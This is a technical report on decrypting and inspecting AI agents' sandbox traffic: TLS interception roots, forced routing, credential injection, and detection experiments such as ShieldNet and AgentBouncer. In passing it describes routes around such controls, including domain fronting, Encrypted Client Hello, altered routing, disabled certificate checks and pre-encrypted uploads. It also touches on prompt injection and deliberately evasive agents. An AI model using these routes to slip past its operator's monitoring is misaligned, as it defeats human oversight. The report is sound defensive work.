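# Where the root of trust should sit when inspecting an AI agent's encrypted traffic

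## What TLS protects and why inspection needs another root of trust

TLS inspection means decrypting network traffic between two computers, reading it, and encrypting it again before passing it on. Companies have used it for years to look for malware and leaked documents in their employees' web traffic. It has risks of its own, and CISA's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019) pointed administrators to a National Security Agency paper on managing them. Some systems that run AI agents now use it too. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, and this report concerns agents that can run code and open network connections. Their code usually runs in a sandbox, a restricted container or virtual machine, and the sandbox's operator wants to know what leaves it.

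Most traffic leaving an AI agent's machine is encrypted with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web connections and lets the client (the program that opens the connection) check which server it has reached. Inspectors usually read this traffic by placing a proxy between the agent and the internet to impersonate each website the agent visits. The agent's machine accepts the impersonation because its operator has configured it to trust a particular signing key. Whoever holds that key can impersonate any website to every machine that trusts it. Where the key should be kept depends on what TLS does and which parts of it an inspector has to undo.

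### The handshake, message by message

*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current text of the standard, lists three properties that a connection should have: the client always authenticates the server, only the two endpoints can read the data, and nobody can alter the data without detection. These properties should hold even against an attacker with "complete control of the network", who would occupy the same position as an inspection proxy.

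Suppose an agent's code fetches a file from GitHub. The client opens with a ClientHello. It carries a single-use random number, the protocol versions and ciphers the client supports, one or more key shares, and some extensions. One extension is the server name (SNI), the hostname the client wants to reach. One machine often serves many sites from a single address, so it needs the name to pick the right certificate. No keys exist yet, so the ClientHello normally travels unencrypted.

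The server answers with a ServerHello, which selects the cipher and contains the server's own key share. The two key shares let the client and server compute a shared secret. In classic Diffie–Hellman key exchange, both sides use the same large prime *p* and base *g*. The client picks a random secret *a* and sends *g^a* mod *p*. The server picks *b* and sends *g^b* mod *p*. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, which gives both of them *g^(ab)* mod *p*. An eavesdropper who sees the two transmitted numbers has no practical way to compute this value. Elliptic-curve versions follow the same logic. TLS feeds the shared value, along with a hash of the messages so far, into a function that derives separate keys for the rest of the handshake and for the data.

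Every message after the ServerHello is encrypted, but the client does not yet have evidence of who is at the other end. It has agreed on a secret with whoever answered, which could be GitHub or someone intercepting the connection.

The server sends evidence of its identity in two messages. The first contains a certificate, in which a certificate authority (CA) vouches with its signature that a certain public key belongs to a certain hostname. Certificates are public, so anyone can send a copy of GitHub's. The server therefore also sends a CertificateVerify message, which contains a signature over the handshake so far, made with the private key that matches the certificate. Because the handshake includes fresh random numbers and key shares from both sides, a signature from an earlier connection is useless in this one. Someone in the middle who substitutes their own key shares can't forward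 GitHub's signature either, because GitHub signed a different handshake.

The client then has to decide whether to believe the certificate. Rescorla leaves the interpretation of certificates to the designers of the software that uses TLS, so this step depends on the program and its settings. Sophos' *Transitive Trust*, an analysis of interception proxies from the days when TLS 1.2 was new, goes through the usual checks:

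- Verify the CA's signature on the certificate.
- Follow the chain through any intermediate CAs up to a root certificate.
- Look for that root in the trust store, the list of root certificates that the program accepts as the start of a valid chain.
- Check the dates, the hostname, and whether the CA has revoked the certificate.

Operating systems ship with a trust store, and some browsers and programming languages include their own. By default, any CA in the store can vouch for any site. Interception relies on this, because the ordinary check doesn't require GitHub's certificate to come from the CA that GitHub uses.

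Each side ends the handshake by sending a keyed checksum of the messages, which confirms that both saw the same ones. The two sides then start exchanging data. A returning client can often reconnect without a new certificate check, because the server may have issued a ticket that the two sides use as a shared key. The later connection relies on the certificate check from the earlier one.

### What an observer still sees

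Someone who watches a TLS connection without decrypting it can see the network addresses and the timing. Rescorla notes that TLS does not hide the length of the data either, although endpoints can pad it. The server name in the ClientHello is also readable unless both sides use the Encrypted Client Hello extension. In *Monsters in the Middleboxes*, Fisher and Valenta describe how the ciphers and extensions offered in the ClientHello can identify many client programs. The server's certificate is readable under TLS 1.2, but TLS 1.3 encrypts it.

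From all this, an operator might learn that the sandbox sent forty megabytes to GitHub at three in the morning, but not whether the data went to the company's own repository or a stranger's, or whether it included customer records. An ordinary proxy would not reveal this either. *Securely deploying AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for people who run its coding agent, describes the traffic through such a proxy as an opaque tunnel whose contents the proxy can neither read nor change.

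### Why a recording is not enough

When older versions of TLS used RSA key exchange, an inspector could record the encrypted traffic and decrypt it later with the server's private key. The client made up a secret, encrypted it with the public key from the server's certificate, and sent it to the server. Anyone with the matching private key could decrypt that message, derive the session keys (the keys that protect a single connection), and read the whole recording, even years later.

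TLS 1.3 removed that method. In a handshake like the one above, the server uses its private key only to sign. The session keys come from *a* and *b*, which the two sides generate for one connection and then erase. This property is called forward secrecy. Someone who later obtains the private key can impersonate the server in new connections but can't decrypt recordings of old ones. A session resumed with a ticket alone, without fresh key shares, loses this protection. Rescorla also warns that software that fails to erase its temporary secrets "in effect creates additional long-term keys that must be protected".

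The change caused trouble for people with ordinary reasons to read traffic. Many enterprises rely on inspection tools for intrusion detection, troubleshooting and fraud monitoring, and some have had difficulty moving to TLS 1.3, according to *Now Available*, an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The guide it announces, *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Newhouse, 2025), demonstrates ways to keep inspecting traffic, but these are for application servers in a company's own data centre, where the company controls the server's end of the connection.

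An agent's operator is at the client end of the connection and would not have GitHub's private key even under the old RSA key exchange, so forward secrecy made little practical difference to the operator. It does mean that the site cannot later help decrypt recorded traffic, even by handing over its private key.

A third party who wants the content therefore has to act during the connection or at one of its ends. It can read the data on the agent's machine before encryption, or on the server after decryption. It can obtain the session keys from a program at one end that exports them. Those keys decrypt only their own connections, and collecting them creates a store of secrets that, under TLS, both sides should have erased. Alternatively, the third party can take part in the connection itself.

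To take part, the proxy has to appear to the client to be the server. It must send its own key share, present a certificate with GitHub's name on it, and sign the handshake with the matching private key. It does not have GitHub's key, so it needs a different certificate for the same name, and a public CA should refuse to issue one to anybody who does not control that name. Sophos describes how Trustwave, a public CA, once issued a subordinate CA certificate for interception that let its holder get around this restriction by signing certificates that most devices on the internet would accept. Trustwave revoked it and promised to issue no more, and Mozilla, which maintains Firefox's trust store, told other CAs not to issue them either.

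The remaining option is a private CA. The operator generates a key pair and adds a new root certificate, the interception root, to the trust store on the agent's machine. Its private key, the interception key, can sign a certificate for any site. The intercepting proxy uses such certificates to terminate the agent's TLS connection, reads the content, and opens a second TLS connection, the upstream connection, to the real server.

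Certificate pinning can prevent a proxy from inspecting traffic this way. A program with pinning accepts only certificates or keys that its developer has fixed in advance, so it rejects the proxy's certificate even though that certificate chains to a root the machine trusts. The operator then has to let that program's traffic through unread or do without the program, unless the developer has made an exception for roots that an administrator installs.

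### Two meanings of "root of trust"

People use the phrase "root of trust" for two different things, and the interception root is a case of both.

One meaning of "root of trust" is the root certificate at the top of a chain of signatures, where the chain has to end. NIST's glossary has a separate term for this, *trust anchor*. One definition it gives is a key that is trusted "because it is built directly into hardware or software", or because someone installed it by a separate secure route, with no other party vouching for it.

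In the other meaning, common in the design of secure computers, a root of trust is a component. NIST's *roots of trust* briefly defines it as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". The 2017 draft of NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* covers the low-level code that starts and runs a computer's devices. It says that other parts of the system rely on the component to behave as expected because they cannot do their job without it, and "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". If the component fails, everything that relies on it fails too, and nothing above it detects the failure.

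The interception root is a trust anchor, since it is in the trust store only because the operator put it there. The interception key and the proxy that uses it together form a root of trust in the sense of the firmware guidelines. The client never sees the real server's certificate, as Sophos points out; it sees one that the proxy generated. If a thief with a copy of the key generated the certificate instead, the chain check would give the same result. "Cannot be detected" is perhaps a little strong, because the operator might learn of the theft some other way, such as from an access log, but the agent's software, which does the check, has no way to notice it.

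Adding a private CA to the trust store matters even though the store already contains dozens of organisations that can each vouch for any site. Public CAs undergo outside audits and risk removal from every browser if they issue a certificate to the wrong party, whereas the protection of a private CA's key depends on its owner. According to NIST, a trust anchor may also carry constraints that limit which names it covers, but these are of little use to an interception root that has to work for every site.

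Interception requires the certificate to be on the agent's machine, but the key can be kept elsewhere. The certificate is public, and reading it does not let anyone sign, so the question of where to put the root of trust is about the key. The firmware guidelines say that vendors usually protect a root of trust by making it immutable or verifying every change to it, and that they often run it in isolation, at a higher privilege level than anything that could modify it. NIST's *Roots of Trust* (2016) adds that many are in hardware so that malware cannot tamper with them. NIST was writing about computer platforms, not proxies, but the reasoning seems to carry over, and it counts against keeping the key anywhere the agent's own code can reach.

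### How an agent differs from an office worker

Companies have long used interception roots. Fisher and Valenta write that network administrators often install them on company machines without the user doing anything, and the proxy then scans incoming traffic for malware and outgoing traffic for sensitive data. An employee may be careless or even dishonest, but most employees do not write software, and they cannot change the trust store on a well-managed laptop.

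An agent routinely writes and runs programs on the machine whose trust store the operator has changed. Those programs open their own connections, and each checks certificates in its own way or not at all. Rescorla writes that a client that skips validation, and has no other way to verify the server's key, has no protection against an active attacker in the middle. Human developers who run into a certificate error behind a corporate proxy sometimes switch the check off, and even an agent that isn't hostile may well do the same to finish its task.

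An agent may also follow instructions that did not come from its operator. A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it can mistake one for the other. Instructions planted in that material are called prompt injection. Anthropic gives the example of a code repository whose README file contains unusual instructions, which the agent might work into its actions in ways the operator did not anticipate. Anthropic designs its models to resist this but still advises further layers of defence. To influence an employee's laptop, an attacker needs access to the laptop or leverage over the employee, but an attacker may be able to influence an agent just by publishing a page that it will read. An operator therefore has to plan for code in the sandbox that serves a stranger's purposes.

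For that reason, Anthropic recommends that high-security deployments keep credentials and other sensitive resources outside the boundary that contains the agent. An interception key is more dangerous than most credentials because a thief on the network path can use it to impersonate any site to every machine that trusts the root, whereas a stolen password opens one account.

Intercepting an agent's traffic is in some ways less risky than intercepting an employee's. An operator can delete a sandbox and its altered trust store after one task, whereas an office laptop may keep its interception root for years while its user logs in to a bank. Sophos also warns companies about legal exposure, because employees may expect their encrypted traffic to stay private. This is less of a problem with an agent's traffic, although that traffic can easily contain personal data about the people the agent works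 for.

An operator who installs an interception root therefore has to decide who holds the interception key and determine whether any code the agent runs could read that key or get something signed with it. Once the proxy is in place, the agent's software also no longer checks the real server, so the connection to the site is only as well protected as the proxy makes it.

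## How an intercepting proxy reads an agent's requests

Suppose an operator has installed the interception root, and the agent's code requests a repository page at `https://github.com/myorg/some-repo`. The request travels over two TLS connections, one from the agent's program to the proxy and one from the proxy to GitHub. Each connection has its own handshake, keys and certificate check.

The order of events below follows the documentation of mitmproxy, an open-source intercepting proxy that some agent systems build on.

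1. The agent's program connects to the proxy and sends a short unencrypted message, `CONNECT github.com:443`. An ordinary proxy would connect to GitHub and copy encrypted bytes in both directions. The intercepting proxy confirms the connection in the same way, but it then answers the TLS handshake itself. Nobody has checked a certificate yet.
2. The program sends its ClientHello, with `github.com` as the server name. The proxy reads the name and pauses the handshake.
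3. The proxy opens the upstream connection and gives GitHub the same server name. GitHub responds with its real certificate, which only the proxy can check. GitHub does not ask for a certificate in return, since most sites identify their users by cookies or tokens that arrive later.
4. The proxy creates a new certificate with the hostnames from GitHub's certificate and signs it with the interception key.
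5. The proxy sends the new certificate to the program and continues the paused handshake. The program checks the proxy's certificate. The name matches and the chain ends at the interception root in the trust store, so the program accepts it.
6. The program sends `GET /myorg/some-repo`, with its headers and any body, and the proxy decrypts it.
7. The proxy compares the request with the operator's rules. It either returns an error to the program or encrypts the request again and sends it to GitHub.
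8. GitHub's reply reaches the proxy, which decrypts it, records or scans whatever the operator has chosen, and encrypts it again for the program.

The proxy contacts GitHub before signing a certificate so that it can copy the names from GitHub's real one. A program sometimes gives the proxy only a network address, and one certificate often covers several hostnames. Copying the names lets the proxy produce a certificate that the program will accept in either case. GitHub therefore receives a connection even when the proxy then blocks the request, unless the proxy has already refused the hostname in the CONNECT message.

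Cloudflare, a network company that also rents out sandboxes, uses a different order. According to its *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026), the proxy makes the certificate from the server name in the ClientHello, then passes the decrypted request to a handler, a small program written by the customer that runs outside the sandbox. The handler decides whether to contact the site. It can also answer the request itself, so a request to an invented hostname can go to a storage service, with no upstream connection and no second certificate to check.

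A program without proxy support will not send a CONNECT message. The operator can instead run the proxy in transparent mode, where a firewall redirects the program's connection to the proxy. The proxy looks up the original destination in the firewall's records, and the rest of the exchange is the same as above.

### Deciding on a request

Once the proxy has the plaintext, its rules can be simple. GitHub's *SSL Bump* documents a firewall for AI agents in which an operator can allow `https://github.com/myorg/*` and block every other repository on the site. Without interception, the firewall can read only the hostname `github.com` and has to allow or block the whole site. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training models by reinforcement learning, describes an ordered list of allow and deny rules on host, path and HTTP method. The paper also describes a policy that can log what it would deny without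 blocking anything, so an operator can test a rule before enforcing it.

The proxy in *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) turns each request into a record of its method, URL and body. If no fixed rule or earlier decision covers the request, a language model judges whether it is safe and whether the agent's task needs it.

Operators often want looser rules while a task installs its dependencies and tighter ones once the agent starts work. Connections opened under the looser rules may still be open when the rules change. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* closes all of them before the switch counts as complete. Cloudflare keeps them open and sends the next request on each one to the new handler. A proxy can keep connections open this way only if it can tell individual requests apart; one that relays an encrypted tunnel has to close the tunnel.

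An intercepting proxy can also cause problems with replies. simedw's *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* describes a system in production at the AI company V7. When a model provider's connection dropped partway through a streamed answer, mitmproxy closed the socket, and the agent's software hung waiting for more. V7's proxy now inserts an error message into the stream before closing it.

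### Forced routing and the added root

Anthropic lists three requirements for inspecting HTTPS traffic to arbitrary services: a proxy outside the agent's container, the proxy's CA certificate in the agent's trust store, and settings that send traffic to the proxy. The settings are environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which programs don't have to use. Common command-line tools like curl, pip and git use them, but the `fetch()` function in Node.js, a widely used JavaScript runtime, ignores them by default. An agent can also unset them. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, describes proxy configuration as a way to provide connectivity rather than containment.

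Containment needs forced routing, in which the network delivers the sandbox's traffic to the proxy or nowhere. Anthropic's guide offers redirection to a transparent proxy to catch programs that ignore the variables. Its hardened container has no external network. Instead, the operator mounts a single Unix socket, a channel between programs on one machine, and the proxy listens at the other end. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents in locked-down environments, uses a firewall rule that applies to the agent's user account, so it also catches any program the agent starts. Joos and Pradel enforce the restriction before the program sends any packet. The kernel passes their software each attempt to open a connection, and the software refuses every destination except the proxy and the local machine.

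V7's design came from finding flaws in simpler ones. Docker, the container software it uses, can create an internal network with no route to the outside, but simedw found that this left Docker's built-in name resolver available and that a container might still reach services on the host. Firewall rules written for IPv4 also did not cover IPv6. V7 now gives each agent run its own network bridge with a single permitted destination, the proxy's address and port. It disables IPv6 on the bridge and removes name lookups from the sandbox. The proxy looks up hostnames instead and rejects any that resolve to a private address. V7 still sets the environment variables, but only so that ordinary software can find the proxy.

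An operator can also believe that a block is in place when it isn't. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a sandbox service for reinforcement learning, reports a live check of six pods (small groups of containers) labelled "no outbound access". All six reached the internet, because only a patched version of the pod-creation software installed the block.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes a version for a much larger fleet. Reflection, an AI company, used sandboxes across more than 20 clusters of machines to train and evaluate Beam, its open-weight model. Agents in these sandboxes needed the network to install software, but Reflection was concerned that unrestricted access could harm outside systems and let the model earn its training reward by cheating.

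Each of Reflection's sandboxes has a separate network component that processes the packets its workload sends. The component opens new connections for the traffic that the policy allows, rather than forwarding the original packets. This works the same way whether the sandbox is a container or a small virtual machine, because Reflection enforces network policy separately from code isolation. Whether traffic is allowed depends on the destination, protocol, name lookup and, where necessary, TLS identity.

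Allowed traffic then travels through a CONNECT tunnel to an egress service shared by the whole cluster. The tunnel carries the sandbox's identity and policy, so the shared service can log requests by sandbox. The service also caches downloads, and the policy can redirect package requests to Reflection's own mirrors. A cache can reuse an HTTPS download only after something has decrypted it, which suggests that interception happens at or before the shared service.

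Without an added root, a proxy can still control where an agent's traffic goes, but it cannot read the encrypted content. *Steerability via constraints* (2026), a paper on overseeing coding agents, describes a sandbox that forces all traffic through a proxy with a list of permitted hostnames. The sandbox has no added CA, and the proxy does not decrypt traffic. This keeps the proxy out of the content but rules out filtering by path or method. The benchmark system in *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) has a similar proxy, which refuses a connection if the TLS server name doesn't match the host the policy allowed.

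If the proxy's root certificate is added to the trust store but traffic isn't forced through the proxy, the proxy can read only what programs send through it. A program that connects directly to GitHub gets GitHub's real certificate and checks it against the public roots, which are still in the trust store.

Deleting the interception root therefore does not let the agent bypass the proxy, as long as the operator enforces routing outside the sandbox. The network still delivers the program's packets to the proxy, which still answers with a certificate signed by the interception key. The program can no longer trace that certificate to a root it trusts, so it ends the connection. It never receives GitHub's real certificate, because the only route leads to the proxy.

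If the program skips the certificate check, its connection to the proxy succeeds, and the proxy reads the request as before. simedw worries that an agent may carry the habit of switching off verification into the code it writes for other people.

The argument fails if the agent can change the routing rules. The agent could then connect directly, using only the public roots, and the operator could not read the traffic. V7's design therefore assumes that the sandbox cannot control the host's network or firewall. The argument also does not apply to sites the operator has exempted from inspection, because the proxy passes their handshakes through and the program checks the real certificates itself.

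### Credential injection

An agent that opens pull requests or calls a paid service needs a token, but the operator may be reluctant to put one in a sandbox that might run untrusted code. With credential injection, the proxy keeps the real token and the sandbox gets a placeholder. V7 sets its API key variables to `sandbox-placeholder` because some client libraries crash at startup without a key.

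Suppose the agent calls GitHub's API. Its program puts a placeholder token in a request header and encrypts the request. The proxy decrypts it, replaces the placeholder with the real token for that host, and encrypts the request again for GitHub. GitHub receives an ordinary authenticated request, and the agent gets the reply without ever holding the real token.

The proxy has to restrict each token to specific hosts. If it replaced the placeholder with the real token in requests to any site, a malicious instruction could get the agent to contact an attacker's server, and the proxy would send the token there. Docker's *Credentials* describes a proxy that adds a stored secret only to requests for the matching domain. Deno, which offers sandboxes for AI-generated code, substitutes each secret only in requests to hosts that the operator approved for it. Cloudflare lets a handler choose a token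 by sandbox as well as by host, so agents in different sandboxes can call the same service with different permissions. The proxy in E2B's *Injecting secrets into requests* adds secrets to HTTPS requests but not to plain HTTP ones, presumably because an unencrypted request would expose the token in transit.

The proxy needs plaintext to do all of this. The header is encrypted, so a proxy that only relays the tunnel cannot find the placeholder. If it altered the encrypted bytes, TLS would detect the change at GitHub's end. An operator who only wants to keep tokens out of the sandbox can therefore end up running an interception root, even with no interest in reading the agent's traffic.

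Some programs can be configured to send their requests to a proxy, so the proxy doesn't need to impersonate another server. Anthropic's coding agent has a setting for this, `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, which covers its model requests. The agent sends them to the proxy as plain HTTP, and the proxy adds the key and makes the encrypted connection. The relay in *Who Grades the Agent?* also adds the model provider's credentials. For other services, the operator can give the agent a tool that makes the authenticated request from outside the sandbox.

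Injection prevents the theft of a token but not its misuse. While the sandbox runs, the agent can make any request the rules allow, with all the token's rights. For example, if the proxy allows every request to GitHub and the token can delete repositories, the agent can delete them.

### Traffic that interception misses or breaks

Installing the root in one place is often not enough, because programs look for trusted roots in different places. Cloudflare's general-purpose containers, unlike its ready-made sandboxes, do not trust the interception root automatically, according to the company's *Handle outbound traffic*. The customer has to copy the certificate into the operating system's trust store when the container starts, because the certificate does not exist before then. Most language runtimes then find it, but some have their own list of roots and need a separate setting. V7 sets five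 environment variables to cover the software its agents use.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, includes Mozilla's list of public CAs. It also trusts the operating system's store by default, according to Anthropic's *Enterprise network configuration*, so it works behind many corporate proxies without further changes. An operator who restricts it to the bundled list would have to add the proxy's certificate separately. Reflection installed its CA in system and runtime-specific trust stores and configured common package managers to use it, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that applications with independent trust stores still need additional work. If the operator forces traffic through the proxy, a program that hasn't been configured to trust the proxy's CA fails to connect, which inconveniences the agent but doesn't let traffic bypass inspection.

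Programs that pin certificates remain a problem, in Reflection's sandboxes as elsewhere. mitmproxy's *About Certificates* recommends exempting the affected sites from interception if their content is unimportant. Reading that content would require modifying the program. Cloudflare also lets administrators exempt applications in Gateway, its corporate inspection service, but its *TLS decryption* warns that they can then no longer log or block individual requests, or scan them for malware or sensitive data. For each exempted site, the operator can again control only whether the agent connects to it.

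Some services use mutual TLS, in which the client must also present a certificate and sign the handshake with its private key. The agent's program signs its handshake with the proxy, but the proxy cannot reuse that signature in its separate handshake with the server. Gateway cannot inspect such connections for this reason. mitmproxy can present a client certificate itself, but only if the operator gives it the client's private key, so the proxy then holds that key as well as the interception key.

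Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides the server name that a proxy may need to choose a rule. Cloudflare suggests disabling ECH in users' browsers. This is probably less of a problem when an agent's program sends a CONNECT message, because that message usually contains the hostname and is sent before the TLS handshake begins.

HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol, runs over UDP, while earlier versions use TCP, so a proxy that handles only TCP never receives it. According to Cloudflare's *HTTP/3 inspection*, this traffic bypasses HTTP inspection in Gateway unless the administrator also turns on a proxy for UDP. When that proxy and decryption are both on, Chrome drops its HTTP/3 connections and retries over HTTP/2, which Gateway can read. GitHub's agent firewall does not support intercepting HTTP/3. Sandbox operators can instead block UDP altogether, as V7 does. A program will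 then fail unless it can fall back to TCP.

URL rules work poorly for WebSocket, which keeps a two-way connection open for many messages. GitHub intercepts these connections but checks its URL patterns only against the opening request, so the rules treat all later messages alike.

Traffic in other protocols may never reach the part of the proxy that inspects content. In Joos and Pradel's proxy, the language model that judges a raw TCP connection receives only the destination host and port. V7 refuses such connections, so an agent that would normally use git over SSH has to use HTTPS.

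Cloudflare sends only traffic on ports 80 and 443 to its handlers. If the customer has disabled general internet access, Cloudflare blocks all other ports, except for DNS lookups through its own servers. But general access is on by default, and the handlers don't receive HTTPS traffic until the customer turns on interception. A customer who writes a handler and leaves the other settings alone will therefore see only the agent's plain HTTP requests, which are probably a small part of what it sends.

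## What reading the content adds to checking the destination

A proxy that checks only hostnames needs no interception key, so the case for interception rests on what the decrypted content adds. How much it adds depends largely on which sites the agent is allowed to reach.

### One allowed site with many owners

Suppose the operator allows `github.com` because the agent works on the company's repositories there. The agent could then make any of these requests:

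- fetch code from a company repository
- push a commit to a stranger's repository
- publish a code snippet under some account
- comment on an issue in one of the company's public repositories and paste a customer's record into the comment

A hostname filter has to allow all four or block all four. The allowed name may also cover other hosts. According to GitHub's *Network Permissions*, an entry for `github.com` in its agent workflows includes subdomains such as `api.github.com`.

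A proxy that can read the decrypted request can tell the four apart, but it needs a different part of the request for each. The path identifies the repository's owner, which separates the company's code from the stranger's. The method is less useful for git, which uses POST for both fetching and pushing. It works better for package registries, where a rule that permits only GET usually lets an agent install packages but not publish them. GitHub's API uses the same path to create a snippet in any account, so the proxy has to identify the account from the token in the header. In the issue comment, the method, path and token are all what the operator would expect, so the proxy has to read the body to find the problem.

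A path rule such as `https://github.com/myorg/*` would therefore block the push to the stranger's repository but allow a comment on the company's own. Path rules are still a large improvement on hostname rules. Interception also lets GitHub's firewall log full URLs instead of only the domain and port, and an investigator would much rather have the URLs after a suspected leak.

Decrypting traffic does not by itself provide any of this. The proxy in Docker's sandboxes decrypts HTTPS by default, which lets it add credentials, but according to Docker's *Network policies* the filtering does not inspect content. Claude Code's sandbox has an experimental setting, `network.tlsTerminate`, that also decrypts traffic so the proxy can insert real credentials, but Anthropic notes that it adds no content filtering. An operator who relies on either feature alone takes on an interception key but still can't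 stop the push to the stranger's repository.

Decryption adds much less if the agent needs only a few single-purpose hosts, such as the company's own API. But coding agents tend to need shared sites. Even Docker's example of a strict policy, meant to allow only package managers, also allows `github.com`.

### The name comes from the client

A hostname filter takes the name from the CONNECT message or the ClientHello, and the program in the sandbox writes both. Large hosting companies serve many sites from the same machines, and the name in the HTTP request can determine which site answers. The filter can't read that name, which doesn't have to match the one it checked.

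Using such a mismatch to get past a filter is called domain fronting. Anthropic warns that code in its sandbox could use this or a similar technique to reach hosts outside the allowlist. Some large hosting companies now reject mismatched requests, but a filter that relays encrypted traffic can't detect the mismatch itself. An intercepting proxy can read both names and refuse the request if they differ. Docker lists this among the checks that an operator loses by exempting a site from interception.

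Even when the name is accurate, an approved site can pass data on. It may publish what it receives, email it to someone, or send it to another service, and the filter cannot detect what happens after the first connection. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the security startup AIR found a flaw in the network filter of Vercel's sandbox that could let an agent send data to a server outside the approved list. Content inspection helps with onward transfer only if something in the original request looks wrong.

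### Encrypted Client Hello

ECH hides the server name by splitting the client's opening message in two. The inner message contains the real server name, encrypted with a public key that the site's hosting provider usually publishes in the domain name system (DNS). The outer message is readable and contains a cover name, often shared by many of the provider's customers.

When a connection uses Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), a filter that reads only the ClientHello learns which provider the program is contacting but not which site. It sees only a cover name that the provider's sites share. Blocking that name also blocks ECH connections to approved sites at that provider, while allowing it allows every site that shares it. If a CONNECT message supplies a hostname, the filter still can't compare it with the encrypted one.

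Operators can prevent most programs from using ECH by withholding the DNS records that contain the keys. V7's sandbox, which has no name lookups, presumably does this as a side effect.

An intercepting proxy can't decrypt the inner message either, because only the provider has the private key. But it can answer the outer message with a certificate for the cover name. Under the ECH standard, a client that accepts this certificate and receives no replacement ECH key treats ECH as disabled by the server and can retry with the real name unencrypted. The client accepts the certificate only because it trusts the interception root, so a filter without an added root can't trigger this retry.

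### Finding malicious tools in traffic

Two experiments from 2026 give some idea of what content inspection achieves in practice. The first concerns tools that do things not mentioned in their descriptions. Agents often get third-party tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to find and call tools. A tool that reports the time could also scan the local network, and neither its description nor its answer would reveal this.

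In *ShieldNet* (2026), Yuan, Chen and colleagues built a test set from 109 real MCP servers with 984 tools. They had a coding agent insert attack scripts into the tools' code while leaving descriptions and outputs unchanged. The scripts used 29 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This gave almost 20,000 combinations of server, tool and technique, including harmless versions.

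Yuan and colleagues' detector records the network packets during each tool call while an intercepting proxy decrypts the requests and replies. It merges both into one timeline, with a line of text for each event. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on about 6,000 examples to label the timeline as harmless or as a particular kind of attack.

The table shows their results for whole tools. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flagged. F-1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of attacks caught, and 1 is a perfect score.

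| Method | False positive rate | F-1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, tool inputs and outputs only | 1.3% | 0.027 |
| GPT-5.2, network traffic | 26.7% | 0.838 |
| ShieldNet | 2.2% | 0.998 |
| ShieldNet without decryption | 89.6% | 0.977 |

Without decryption, the detector flagged nine in ten harmless tools, often because it mistook ordinary encrypted traffic for data theft. Its F-1 was still 0.977 because few of the test cases were harmless. An older intrusion detector in the same comparison flagged every harmless case and scored 0.974, which is possible only if about 95% of the cases were attacks. In real use, the great majority would be harmless. Yuan and colleagues also report a false positive rate of 0.8% for individual traffic recordings, so a thousand harmless tool runs would produce about eight false alarms. If one run in a thousand were malicious, most alarms would still be false.

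In one of their sample traces, a user asks for the time in Kolkata, and the tool then sends dozens of queries to a network device. Those queries are readable without decryption. Decryption reveals the agent's exchange with its model provider, including the user's question. That content seems to have helped mainly by showing what the tool was supposed to be doing, which made unrelated traffic easier to recognise.

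The numbers warrant caution. If the model was trained on timelines with decrypted events and then tested on timelines without them, some of the jump to 89.6% would come from that mismatch rather than the missing information. Yuan and colleagues also kept only techniques that left a verifiable pattern in the traffic.

A more serious worry is that the detector could have learned to spot marker signals instead of the attacks. Each attack script sent a marker, such as a ping, to confirm that it had run. These markers may have stayed in the test traffic, since the sample trace contains pings. The detector also scored well on three techniques that Yuan and colleagues had left out of its training, with F-1 scores from 0.949 to 0.982, but a shared marker would raise those scores too.

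ShieldNet raises an alarm rather than blocking traffic. In the live demonstration, it made a prediction after every 50 new packets, so a short upload could finish before the next prediction. It also can't detect an attack that stays on the machine, such as deleting files.

### Judging individual requests

Joos and Pradel's AgentBouncer, whose proxy was mentioned earlier, decides whether to allow an action before it takes effect. It applies the same mix of fixed rules and language-model judgement to system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open files or start processes.

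Joos and Pradel combined 85 attack goals with ordinary programming tasks. They delivered each goal in four ways: an instruction in the task, a malicious tool, a planted script, and a repository whose code triggered the attack. Of the resulting 340 attacks, 99.41% succeeded against an unprotected agent and 10.59% against one with AgentBouncer. In runs without an attack, the agent solved about as many tasks with AgentBouncer as without it (72.94% against 71.47%). Those runs took 47 seconds longer and cost $0.0036 more on average, since the language model had to judge only about 8 of some 28,000 actions.

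Many of the attacks involved only local files, so the headline result doesn't measure the value of decryption. A comparison with AgentSentinel, an earlier defence that monitors system events, is a better measure. AgentSentinel can't read the URL or body of a request, and it classified the connection to the attacker as safe in 32 of 100 network attacks. AgentBouncer made that mistake in 2. The systems differ in other ways, so the ability to read requests may not explain the whole gap.

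In one attack, a script read a configuration file and posted it to a host named like a telemetry service. AgentBouncer's model usually allowed the script to read the file, since reading it was harmless on its own. The model refused every attempt to post the file, once because the request sent "workspace content, including a PAM security configuration, to an unrelated telemetry host", a reason based on both the body and the destination. But a strict list of approved hostnames would have blocked the same request without decryption.

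Neither experiment compares content inspection with a list of approved destinations, so neither shows how much inspection adds for an operator who already has one. AgentBouncer's attacks ran against servers that Joos and Pradel controlled, so the results don't show how well it would handle a stranger's repository on an approved site. Joos and Pradel also assume that the agent may make mistakes or follow planted instructions but is not malicious, and the attacks in *ShieldNet* are scripts that don't adapt to the detector. An agent deliberately trying to get data past an inspector could do better than either set of attacks.

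### Content that stays encrypted

An intercepting proxy removes only the TLS layer, so if a program encrypts a file before uploading it, the proxy still can't read the request body. Backup programs and password managers do this for ordinary reasons. The method, path, headers and size remain readable, so the operator can still block uploads to unfamiliar destinations. Blocking every unreadable body would be safer but would also stop legitimate encrypted files, and a proxy can't always tell encrypted data from compressed data.

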